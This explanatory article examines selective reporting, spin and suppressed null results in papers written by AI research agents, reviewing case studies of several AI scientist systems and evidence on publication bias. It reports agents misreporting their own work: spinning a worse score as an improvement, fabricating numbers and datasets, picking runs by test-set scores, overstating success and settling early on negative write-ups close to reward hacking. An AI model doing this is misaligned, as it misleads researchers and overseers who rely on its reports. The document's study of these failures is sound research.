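# Selective reporting, spin and suppressed null results by AI research agents

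## What counts as selective reporting, and how an AI agent produces a research paper

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that plans experiments, runs them and reports the results. An AI scientist system is a pipeline of such agents that turns an idea into a finished paper. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released an early and much-discussed one, The AI Scientist, in 2024. Companies and universities have since built many more, mostly for machine learning research, where an experiment needs only a computer. Researchers who compared the papers with the underlying experiments have found inflated claims, failed runs left out, and negative findings presented as partial successes. Human scientists do these things too. They prefer to publish what worked, which creates a surplus of positive results in the literature, known as publication bias.

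Researchers use these labels differently. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, include any system in which a language model chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, reserves the name "AI Scientist" for systems that also form hypotheses and revise them in light of results, and notes that a language model that writes a paper need not qualify. The broader definition is enough here, because an agent can misreport an experiment even if it didn't form the hypothesis.

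### Twelve runs

Suppose an agent has an idea for a better way to train an image classifier. The standard recipe gets 80.0% of test images right, and this score is the baseline the new recipe has to beat. The agent tries the new recipe in twelve runs. A run is one execution of an experiment with one configuration and one random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. The same code with another seed gives a slightly different score. Three runs crash or hit the time limit. The other nine finish with accuracies of 78.9, 79.2, 79.4, 79.6, 79.7, 79.8, 79.9, 80.6 and 80.9%. Two beat the baseline, and the agent writes in the abstract that the new recipe improves accuracy.

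A run fails if it crashes, if the agent abandons it or if it misses its target, so ten of the twelve runs here failed. Judging whether the recipe works requires considering all the runs together. The nine finished runs average 79.8%, about 0.2 points below the baseline. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repetitions of the experiment, would capture the true value 95% of the time. If the baseline score is treated as exact, the interval here runs from roughly 0.7 points worse to 0.3 points better. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the recipe changed nothing, is about 0.33. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The agent therefore has a null result, meaning a completed test that did not detect the effect it looked for.

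Whether the agent has anything more depends on how large a gain would matter. If only a full point would justify the new recipe, the agent has a negative result, a finding that counts against the method, because the interval excludes a gain that large. If 0.2 points would be worth having, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes both a useful gain and no gain. If the recipe caused the three crashes by making training unstable, the average over the nine runs that finished overstates its performance.

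It also matters which data the agent measured accuracy on. Machine learning researchers divide their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set and compare settings and versions on the validation set. They leave the test set unused until the end, so that the score on it estimates how the model will do on data that wasn't used to build it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, for example, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave AI scientist systems small artificial datasets with 2,000 training examples, 500 validation examples and 1,000 test examples. An agent that looks at all its test scores and keeps the best two is using the test set as a second validation set, and the scores it keeps will on average be too high, even if the method does nothing. Choosing which run or analysis to report after seeing its result is called post-hoc selection.

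The abstract of the twelve-run paper could go wrong in several ways, and they call for different checks.

| Sentence in the abstract | What the logs contain | Term |
|---|---|---|
| "The new recipe raises accuracy to 80.9%." (No mention of other runs.) | One run of twelve scored 80.9%. | Selective reporting |
| "Results are encouraging, with gains of up to 0.9 points." (A full table of runs follows.) | The average run was worse than the baseline. | Spin |
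| "Accuracy reaches 82.4%." | No run scored 82.4%. | Fabricated number |
| "Test accuracy reaches 81.7%." | 81.7% is a validation score. | Misattributed number |

Selective reporting means choosing which runs, measures or analyses to report based on their results. Spin is wording or emphasis that makes a result look better than the data warrant. A reader with the full results table can catch spin, but can't detect selective reporting from the paper alone because the omitted results aren't in it.

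### Where the word "spin" comes from

The term "spin" entered research on research through medicine. Doctors were discussing it in the *British Medical Journal* as early as 1995, but *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron et al., 2010) defined it in a way that others could apply. The definition covers reporting strategies, "whatever their motive", that present a treatment as beneficial despite a nonsignificant primary outcome or that distract the reader from that outcome. Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trial reports in which the primary outcome, the main measure of whether the treatment worked, showed no significant difference. They found spin in the conclusions of more than half of the abstracts.

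The clause about motive is there because a paper's text rarely shows why its findings were spun. Spin can come from ignorance, unconscious bias or a wish to deceive, according to Boutron and colleagues, quoted in *"Spin" in wound care research*. Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the paper. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, a study of documents from litigation over the drug Neurontin, identified spin in publications from eight of twelve trials. For one of them, internal company emails that the journal's readers would not have seen described the decision to spin the findings.

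The definition has the same advantage when the author is a language model, because a reader can compare a sentence with the results and call it spin without any theory of what happened inside the model. It does need one adjustment, since machine learning papers seldom name a primary outcome in advance. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) offers a broader definition that fits them better, covering reporting practices that distort the interpretation of results so that readers see them in a more favourable light. The vocabulary of spin carries over unchanged. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* lists "encouraging" and "trend toward improvement" among the phrases used for non-significant findings in cancer trials.

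The AI Scientist supplied a clean specimen early on. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, went through one of the system's papers, on diffusion models (programs that learn to generate data by removing noise). The measure was a distance between generated and real data, so lower was better. On one dataset the distance rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the paper called this a "3.3% improvement". Yet the main numbers matched the experimental logs exactly, and the paper contained results for every experiment the system had run. It had spin, then, with no selective reporting and no fabricated number among the main results. (The paper did name the wrong type of graphics processor, which the agent had no way of knowing.)

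### From idea to paper

Lu and colleagues' system and two others show the usual sequence of stages. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's successor system, and *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the chip company AMD and two universities. Information can drop out at every stage. It often remains in the trace log, the step-by-step record of the agent's commands and their outputs, but the finished paper does not include the log.

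The first version of The AI Scientist starts from a template, a small working program that reproduces a baseline, and one or two example ideas. The language model proposes about fifty more, grades them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and discards those too similar to papers in a literature database. On the diffusion topic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 turned 51 ideas into 38 papers, while GPT-4o turned 51 into 16. Most of GPT-4o's other 35 ideas failed at the experiment stage, which only 17 ideas passed. A reader of one of those 16 papers learns nothing about the 35 ideas that didn't produce one. Agent Laboratory avoids this loss because a person supplies the idea.

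The next stage is planning the experiments. In Agent Laboratory, two agents acting as a doctoral student and a postdoc discuss the design until they agree, and the postdoc agent submits it as instructions for the later stages. The AI Scientist plans a list of experiments, runs the first, looks at the result and plans again, up to five times. Good researchers also change course when data come in, but after five rounds the hypothesis in the introduction may be one the agent arrived at in round four, and the reader cannot tell. Preregistration is meant to show whether the hypothesis came before the results. It is a dated record of the hypothesis, measures and analysis, made before anyone has seen results.

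When the agent writes code, it also tries to fix its own errors. The AI Scientist gets up to four further attempts after a crash or time-out, while Agent Laboratory gets three attempts at a repair before it moves on to a different change. Readers don't learn how many attempts were made or, worse, whether the code still does what the paper describes. Luo and colleagues found that both Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 occasionally made up datasets, or used only part of the data they had received, without disclosing this in the paper. In one test, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, which should cap accuracy at about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported 95% or even 100%, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*.

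The AI Scientist-v2 organises its experimental runs as a tree. Each node holds one version of the experiment with its code, scores and any error message, and the system adds nodes by repairing a broken one or refining a good one. It labels a node "buggy" if the code fails or if a second model that inspects the plots finds a missing legend or an unclear label. A run that finishes with a poor score may get no descendants, because the search favours the nodes that look most promising. The finished tree may therefore contain many abandoned branches, some ended by crashes, some by unclear plots and some by poor scores.

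The twelve-run problem is built into the way these systems choose results. At the end of each phase of experiments, a language model in The AI Scientist-v2 picks the best-performing node, and the next phase builds on it. The system then repeats the winner with other seeds and reports a mean and standard deviation. This guards against one lucky seed, but the figures describe only the winner and leave out the alternatives it beat. Agent Laboratory keeps a pool of its highest-scoring programs, and each new program has to displace a weaker one to get in. A language model scores each program from 0 to 1 on how well its code and output fit the plan. Luo and colleagues found that the internal scoring in both systems had access to test-set results and favoured experiments with strong test scores, even where training or validation results were weak. The reported result lacks a denominator, the number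 of runs it was chosen from. A run ledger, a complete list of all runs started and their outcomes from which nobody can silently remove an entry, would preserve that number.

The AI Scientist writes its paper from its plots and the notes it made after each experiment, in the style of a laboratory journal. Its prompt tells it to use only real results from these. This instruction guards against fabricated numbers but does much less to prevent spin, as the "3.3% improvement" showed. It also means that anything the agent didn't note down is unlikely to reach the paper. In Agent Laboratory, the student and postdoc agents discuss the results before the write-up until they agree on an interpretation that could contribute to "a compelling academic paper". This goal doesn't ask them to say anything false, but when nine accuracies are scattered around a baseline, it probably favors reporting only the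 two that look best.

The last step is automated review by an LLM judge, a language model that grades a paper or checks its claims. The judge in The AI Scientist reads the raw text of the finished PDF and no logs, so it cannot detect a run that the paper omits. It can also miss problems in the text itself. It recommended rejecting the diffusion paper, but the five weaknesses it listed did not include the worsened score that the paper called an improvement. Agent Laboratory uses an adapted version of the same reviewer, and its student agent reads the reviews and decides whether to finish or return to an earlier stage. Schmidgall and colleagues found that the automated reviewers gave papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8, so an agent that revises until the automated score is high enough may stop far too early.

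### Where such systems stand in late 2026

Sakana's work appeared in *Nature* in March 2026. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes its main achievement as a manuscript that passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, and reports that the workshop's acceptance rate was 70%. The team submitted three papers, and one passed. According to The Brighter Side's *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, researchers went through the system's output and picked papers that suited the workshop's theme, had working code and were properly formatted.

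The successful paper reported a negative result. The system had tried an extra training term meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways, and Yamada and colleagues say it brought no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. So an AI scientist system can write up a failure plainly. It is unclear from this case how often it does so unprompted, because the workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites disappointing results, and the people who chose the submissions were looking for papers that fitted.

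Newer models have made the engineering much more reliable. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*, describes a test by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues. They gave the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to a system running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The system completed hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors, and it caught some of its own fabrications. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded its work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. It had settled on a hypothesis too early, failed to backtrack when a method broke down and reviewed itself too leniently, and its conclusions shrank until they meant very little. Two projects are a small sample, but the system failed at judging results, which is also where selective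 reporting and spin arise.

Outsiders can rarely check that judgement. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable systems, a few of them from neighbouring fields such as chemistry, and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

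## What expert reviewers found in individual AI research systems

Researchers who run a system themselves can check the finished paper against the code and outputs, instead of relying on what the system's developers choose to release. If they know the subject, they can also judge whether the conclusions follow from the experiments. Three teams have done this in detail, with models ranging from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.8.

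### Seven papers on recommender systems

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, so their failure rates may not hold for current systems. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, programs that predict which films or products a user will like. A third-year computer science student prepared the template, a simple algorithm trained on a small dataset of film ratings. The team supplied two ideas and the system added ten. It classified all twelve as novel, although several were well known.

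The system failed to test five of the twelve ideas because it couldn't fix its own coding errors, often cycling through faulty versions of the same program. It wrote a manuscript about each of the other seven, for about $6 each in model fees. Beel and colleagues found incorrect or hallucinated numbers in four of these manuscripts, among both the performance metrics and the hyperparameters (the settings of the training procedure). Their count doesn't separate fabricated numbers from misattributed ones.

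Some conclusions had no support even where the code ran. One supplied idea concerned cross-validation. The ordinary k-fold version tests a model by splitting the data into k parts, training k times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the scores. The variant under test, e-fold cross-validation, tries to save energy by choosing a smaller number of parts, e, that still gives a reliable estimate. The system planned to compare values of e from 2 to 5 but used 2 throughout, and it didn't re-run the k-fold baseline. It then presented e-fold as superior to k-fold. Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible, since e-fold can at best match k-fold's performance while using less energy.

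Another manuscript presented an algorithm as energy-efficient. Training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds and prediction error improved, but memory use rose. The manuscript didn't discuss the extra memory or whether the one-second gain could be due to chance. None of the manuscripts included confidence intervals or p-values.

The system's automated reviewer recommended rejecting all seven manuscripts. It rightly criticized the single small dataset but overlooked the missing sections and the flawed results. Its rejections were little evidence of poor quality, because when the team gave it ten papers by human researchers, it rejected nine, including four that conference reviewers had accepted.

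### Four attempts and one publication

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn an idea into a machine learning paper with six agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did the programming and writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, an online conference that required AI to do most of the work. The conference accepted 48 of 314 submissions, according to Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*.

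Trehan and Chopra describe a failure called "overexcitement", in which agents declared success when an experiment had plainly failed and inflated the importance of their results. Claude Code would call the work "the first ever paper" in its area or claim "seminal contributions", whatever the results. Trehan and Chopra traced part of this to how the agents evaluated experiments. The agents relied on report files that the coding agent had written while running the experiment and didn't check the raw logs, so an optimistic summary from one stage was used as evidence in the next.

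In one abandoned project on world models, networks that learn to predict how an environment will change, the agent had to rebuild a published system called Dreamer as its baseline. It mistakenly gave this baseline dummy rewards of zero, so the part that learns from rewards had nothing to learn. The baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agent still tested the new method against it. A separate agent that evaluated the output caught the problem and rated the fidelity of the implementation "Low".

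The project that succeeded was about jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. The agents planned to sample several answers to the same prompt and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. When the first test failed, the agent responsible for revisions proposed studying the failure instead. The published abstract discloses that the method missed 85% to 98% of jailbreaks, mostly because well-trained models refuse in the same stock phrases every time and the detector classifies consistent answers as safe.

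The agents' first draft stressed the positive aspects of the work and played down its limitations. It took a person to notice that some outputs were degenerate (broken or uninformative) and some results were not statistically significant. Trehan and Chopra then edited the text with Claude Code in two rounds, the second to tone down overoptimistic claims. On the conference's disclosure checklist, they put the writing in the category for at least 95% AI, with a human "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. That may well be accurate as a share of the words, but anyone who judged the system by its accepted paper would think it reported its results more candidly than it did.

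Trehan and Chopra didn't measure how often any of this happened. People also stopped most of the failed experiments, so it is unknown how the agents would have written them up.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the full study behind the Princeton test with two NeurIPS submissions, had a stronger basis for comparison. In its method, called shadow evaluation, an agent works on the same question as an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's original authors, who have spent months on the question, then grade the agent's result.

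One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a "trait space" and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other, from the University of Toronto, concerned TabPFN, a model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. Its accuracy can drop without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design a method that used TabPFN's internal workings to detect such drops, and explain why the same method would be impossible or work less well on other kinds of model.

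Both agents ran inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent framework. Each had a virtual machine, web access and an allowance for graphics processors, in addition to the $3,000 in model credits. Each could also request reviews from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers stepped in three times: to fix a software bug, to extend the deadline from five days to six, and to ask for a rewrite because the drafts were inscrutable.

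| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, thought the results came from "post hoc choices". The agent first studied five traits that looked hand-picked (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and the findings didn't extend when it expanded the set to ten. The agent measured each trait mainly by counting words from a list, after training the model on text typical of that trait, so the score could rise just because the model had picked up the vocabulary.

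Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, found that the alarm the agent ended up recommending largely repeated published methods. The alarm beat two established detectors on artificial data shifts, but the agent had reimplemented one of them itself even though the original code was public. On real shifts, the agent didn't compare the alarm with those detectors, and the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

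### Caveats in place of a new design

The agents had received much of this criticism from their own self-review before they submitted. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the self-review never recommended acceptance, and its final comments overlapped heavily with those of the human experts. For example, it called the traits in the personality paper "the friendliest possible case". A researcher who accepted that objection would pick traits on a principled basis and rerun the study. The agents instead mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats until one could characterize the paper as "honest", as Kirgis and colleagues put it.

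The agents had the resources to redesign the studies. The one working on the personality paper spent just over a third of its model budget, and the one working on TabPFN spent about 40%. One of them stopped work with seven hours left, even though its self-review had just turned the paper down once more. Both agents put too much weight on the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts, and cited its verdict in their final reports.

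The agents responded to some criticism. After a harsh early review, the agent on the personality paper ran stronger experiments, including one that gave a rival method the same training budget. That comparison overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent accepted the result. But the new experiments kept the original design and used the same kinds of traits and data.

Caveats are the right response to weaknesses that nobody can fix. When the authors could have fixed a weakness but added a caveat instead, the weak finding stays in the paper and readers have to discount it themselves. If there are enough caveats, readers can no longer tell what the finding was. Africa described the prose as so heavily hedged that it often obscured "what was actually done and found", and the self-review had already criticized a 40-line block of hedging. Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty commendable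 and its limitations well documented, but gave it the lowest mark for quality. Checking such papers for spin would reveal little, because their problems are in the experiments.

### From a few failed signals to no signal at all

The TabPFN paper contained one serious overstatement, about a negative finding. The agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it stopped looking for the kind of detector requested and argued that none could exist. Nguyen called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that there was no usable signal.

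According to Nguyen's summary, the paper made two negative claims, and they need different kinds of support. The first is that no detector can identify a change in how labels depend on the inputs if the inputs themselves look the same as before. This holds without any experiment, because the detector never receives the new labels and so has no evidence of the change. The second is that, when the inputs do change, signals from inside the model offer no advantage over methods that ignore its internals. This claim covers every possible internal signal, but the agent tested only a handful. To support it, the agent needed an argument that also covered the untested signals, or at least a much wider search.

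Even for the signals the agent tested, a null result is informative only if the test had a good chance of detecting a real effect. Statisticians call this chance the test's power. If one of six signals is useful and the test for it has a power of 50%, the agent will miss it half the time and get six null results. Kirgis and colleagues judged the agents' experiments underpowered, and nearly all the data shifts in this project were artificial.

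The agent had raised the same objection in its self-review, where it wrote that a null result over "six hand-designed statistics" doesn't establish that there is no advantage, but the claim stayed in the paper. In Nguyen's experience, these particular signals don't work, so a paper that reported only their failure would probably have been correct, though modest.

A null result in the personality paper is open to similar doubt. The agent trained a model on the style of misaligned answers and found that the model did not then behave badly in general. Africa listed this among the paper's strengths because it was unexpected. But in the same review, Africa suggested that the model did not behave badly largely because the training sets were small, and bad behaviour is hard to elicit anyway. If so, the result is inconclusive.

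The set-up may have encouraged negative papers. The agents had to produce a paper, so an agent that ran out of ideas could only write up its failures. Some of the collaborators thought that settling early on a negative result was close to reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task).

### Concealment, and how far the cases reach

Kirgis and colleagues used a narrower definition of reward hacking, limited to hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion. They read the raw model calls and the code and found no evidence of it. In a survey before the experiments, seven of twelve collaborators had expected the agents to select results or analyses to get the finding they wanted. Instead, the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them as the results came in. Subagents hallucinated or misrepresented results five times, but the main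 agent, which was instructed to double-check their work, caught all five.

This is compatible with Africa's complaint about post hoc choices, because an agent can disclose everything it did and still have chosen its traits and measures badly or too late.

A repeat of the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's Codex software, had a similar outcome. The agent registered its hypotheses, reported a negative finding and found a dataset with a real shift. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, and by the time it had settled on a candidate, little money was left for larger experiments.

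The reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had answered the same questions themselves, and they were co-authors of the study. In a comment he marked as unsuitable for a real review, Africa said the agent had missed the point of the human team's paper. An outside referee could not have made that criticism. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They have published the expert reviews, so others can at least judge the objections on their merits.

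These studies covered too few projects to estimate how often agents misreport results. If agents concealed results in half of all projects, a reviewer who checked two would still find both clean a quarter of the time. Beel and colleagues found faults in four of seven manuscripts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. Even that range depends on treating the manuscripts as independent, although they shared a template and a dataset. The three studies also can't be used to identify a trend, because the models, tasks and reviewers all changed between them. Case studies can establish that a failure occurs and trace how it came about, but estimating how common it is requires larger samples. In one such sample, Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 agent-written papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity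 Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

### The developers' reply

On 6 May 2026, Nihar Shah spoke at a research integrity conference in Vancouver about the controlled tests he had run with Luo and Kasirzadeh, according to the Chinese journal 科技导报 (2026). Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, later called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. He added that current systems come with many disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, one of the developers of The AI Scientist, agreed that people should not simply publish what the systems produce, and pointed out that his system watermarks its papers.

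Shah is concerned that oversight may not catch the problem. He said the misconduct took "a lot of sleuthing" to find, and that authors could publish affected work without knowing it. NDTV adds that researchers under pressure to publish may not check every step. Atoosa Kasirzadeh places the responsibility on developers, telling them in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (2025), a talk on the same tests, that rigor is not optional.

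Oversight worked for Trehan and Chopra, who caught the flattering draft before it went out, but they had followed the project from the start and knew the results. Beel and colleagues put the human effort at about 3.5 hours per manuscript, compared with 10 to 20 hours for an experienced researcher writing a comparable paper alone. Much of the system's appeal is the time it saves, and properly checking the code and logs would use up a good part of that time. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in-depth grading took experts days. Watermarking a paper as machine-written may make readers more careful, but it doesn't give them the missing runs.

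Agents may be able to do some of the checking. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a later experiment, co-led by Schmidgall, in which agents shared a preprint server and reviewed one another's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. The number of corrections doesn't show how many errors went uncorrected.

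## How publication bias reaches a language model

The agents in these case studies exaggerated in ways familiar to journal editors. Language models learn to write from human text, including scientific papers, and human scientists mostly publish what worked. The agents may therefore be imitating a literature that leaves out most failures. This explanation needs separate evidence that the literature is biased, that models reproduce the bias, and that the bias is why agents misreport their experiments.

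### How much is missing from the literature

Fanelli (2010), in *“Positive” Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, randomly sampled 2,434 papers that declared they had tested a hypothesis, drawn from 10,837 journals, and found that 84% reported full or partial support for the hypothesis. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry. In computer science, the field closest to the work of most AI research agents, the odds of a positive result were about twice those in space science, but the confidence interval for that ratio ran from just under 1 to 4.4, so the two fields may not differ.

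A later study by Fanelli of 4,656 papers found that the share reporting positive results rose from 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007. According to *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, the number of negative results did not fall, but the number of positive results grew faster.

A high share of positive results doesn't prove bias, because researchers may be good at picking hypotheses that turn out to be true. But statistical power limits how high the share can be without bias. Suppose a fraction π of the tested hypotheses is true, the tests detect true effects with power P, and false hypotheses pass at a rate α, usually 5%. The share of positive results is then πP + (1 − π)α. If P is larger than α, this share can't exceed P, even if every hypothesis is true. Complete reporting would therefore yield 91.5% positive results only if the tests had a power of at least 91.5%.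 Fanelli counted partial support as positive, which loosens the limit a little. Psychology is notorious for low power, and Scheel, in *Positive result rates in psychology*, concludes that the field probably under-reports negative results.

Direct evidence of publication bias requires a list of studies that includes the unpublished ones. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used such a list, the archive of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists on representative samples. TESS reviews proposals and requires adequate statistical power, so weak designs can't explain most of the null results. The team traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they found none. They classified each result as the original researchers had described it.

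| Result | Studies | Published | Written up, not published | Never written up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 62% | 34% | 4% |
| Mixed | 82 | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Null | 48 | 21% | 15% | 65% |

Researchers never wrote up most of the null results, so editors had no chance to reject them. Among the studies that were written up, the chance of publication did not differ significantly by result, but only 17 of these studies had null results, too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen thought it had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had later published papers that supported their original hypotheses with results from smaller convenience samples.

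Published papers also omit some outcome variables. Franco and colleagues compared questionnaires with the resulting articles and found an average of 8.7 outcome variables in the questionnaires and 5.5 in the articles.

A registered report removes the incentive to hide a null result, because the journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the outcome. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled standard papers. It was supported in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this difference may arise because researchers use registered reports for riskier hypotheses. *Preregistration in practice* cites two other comparisons with smaller gaps, with positive shares of 79% against 64% and 66%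 against 48%, but both included ordinary preregistered studies, which journals can still reject after seeing the results.

### Four routes into an agent

Publication bias could enter through a model's pretraining data, the papers an agent retrieves during a project, the example papers in its prompts, or the automated reviewer that scores its drafts.

Pretraining is the broadest route, but the measurements above apply to it imperfectly, because the best of them come from fields whose preprints are mostly missing from the training data. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, note that common pretraining collections include most of the full text on arXiv, a preprint server, but very little from the servers for biology, medicine and social science. About 73% of arXiv papers are in computing, mathematics and neighbouring fields,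 where much of the work is engineering and doesn't test a hypothesis in the classical sense.

Pretraining text also contains forum threads and bug reports, where people often complain about failures, but it rarely contains failures written up as finished papers. If a model has learned the bias as a feature of research papers, an agent built on it could record a crash accurately in its log and still write a positive abstract.

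Retrieval can add to the problem. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that a search phrased as a hypothesis will match supporting papers more closely than records of failed tests, which may use different language. Authors are also less likely to put negative findings in the title, abstract or keywords, where search systems look. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the psychological theory that self-control runs down with use. A large preregistered study across many laboratories found little support for it. An agent that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose an intervention based on ego depletion and cite plenty of real evidence. Novelty checks have the same weakness, because an idea that someone tested but never published will look new.

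Papers used as examples in prompts probably come from the accepted literature, perhaps from its most admired papers, so they have likely been through even more selection. Neither Chauhan nor Bao and colleagues measured this.

Automated reviewers may pick up the biases of the literature they were trained on. Bao and colleagues compared three LLM judges with scientists who rated research ideas for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on any of these criteria, and the judges mostly gave scores just above the middle of the scale. The team then trained a model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their preferences better. It may also have learned their biases, since the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own and were most willing to adopt those they already thought likely to be true. The experiment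 tested only ratings of ideas, so it can't show how scientists or models would judge a paper with a null result.

### The null result gap

Chauhan has tried to put a number on the distortion. The "null result gap", Δ, is a difference between two probabilities, both taken over hypotheses in the published literature available to the system:

Δ = Pr(the literature presents the hypothesis as successful) − Pr(the hypothesis is true or replicates)

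Chauhan assumes that the psychology literature presents about 92% of hypotheses as successful. In a well-known project, only about 36% of 100 psychology studies replicated, so Δ, the difference between the two rates, is roughly 0.56. The estimate is 0.60 for drug discovery, based partly on a report that researchers could reproduce only 11 of 53 landmark preclinical studies, and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan describes these as order-of-magnitude estimates for fields with unusually well-documented replication records. There is no estimate for machine learning.

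Despite its name, the gap measures false or fragile claims among published papers, not missing null results. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, 30 are true, and journals publish only those 30, as successes. Everything in the literature is correct, so Δ is zero, yet the training data it provides for a model would contain no failures. False or fragile claims often result from selective publication, but they also come from small samples and flexible analysis, and a failed replication doesn't always mean that the original claim was false.

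Chauhan also proposes an amplification index for AI scientist systems. It multiplies factors of 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for generation and 1.2 for evaluation to reach 2.18. With more cautious factors of 1.2, 1.15 and 1.1, the product is still 1.52. The definition requires every factor to be at least 1, so the index could never show that a pipeline reduces the bias. None of the factors comes from measurements of an AI scientist system. The retrieval factor rests partly on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. That selection determines what enters the literature, so Δ should already reflect it. The evaluation factor draws on the tendency of LLM judges to prefer longer answers and those they see first, which has no obvious connection with positive results.

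The work is a single-author position paper in the 2026 proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It calls the multipliers first-order estimates and lists the experiments needed to calibrate them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) likewise asserts in its conclusion that systems learning from a positively biased record inherit the bias, but neither paper measures this effect.

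### What models propose, and what changed after ChatGPT

Bao and colleagues collected data on models using 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had a model extract the puzzle behind each paper, its factual background and the authors' hypotheses. After removing cases where the puzzle revealed the hypothesis, they asked 26 language models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. They then asked authors to rate five of the proposals for their own paper. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 sets of ratings in the final data.

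The finding about null results doesn't depend on those ratings. The team trained a classifier to recognise null hypotheses (explicit claims of no effect, relationship or difference) and counted how often people and models proposed them. People did so infrequently, and all 26 models did so less often. Two "deep research" agents, which can search the web as they work, also rarely proposed them. The abstract's claim that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses is stronger than the result in the body of the paper.

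The comparison is uneven because the models proposed hypotheses before seeing any data, while the human hypotheses came from finished preprints. An author who found no effect may have rewritten the introduction to predict none, which would raise the human rate of null predictions. The puzzles may also discourage null answers. In the paper's example, the question is why group loans achieve higher repayment rates than individual loans, which assumes there is a difference. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

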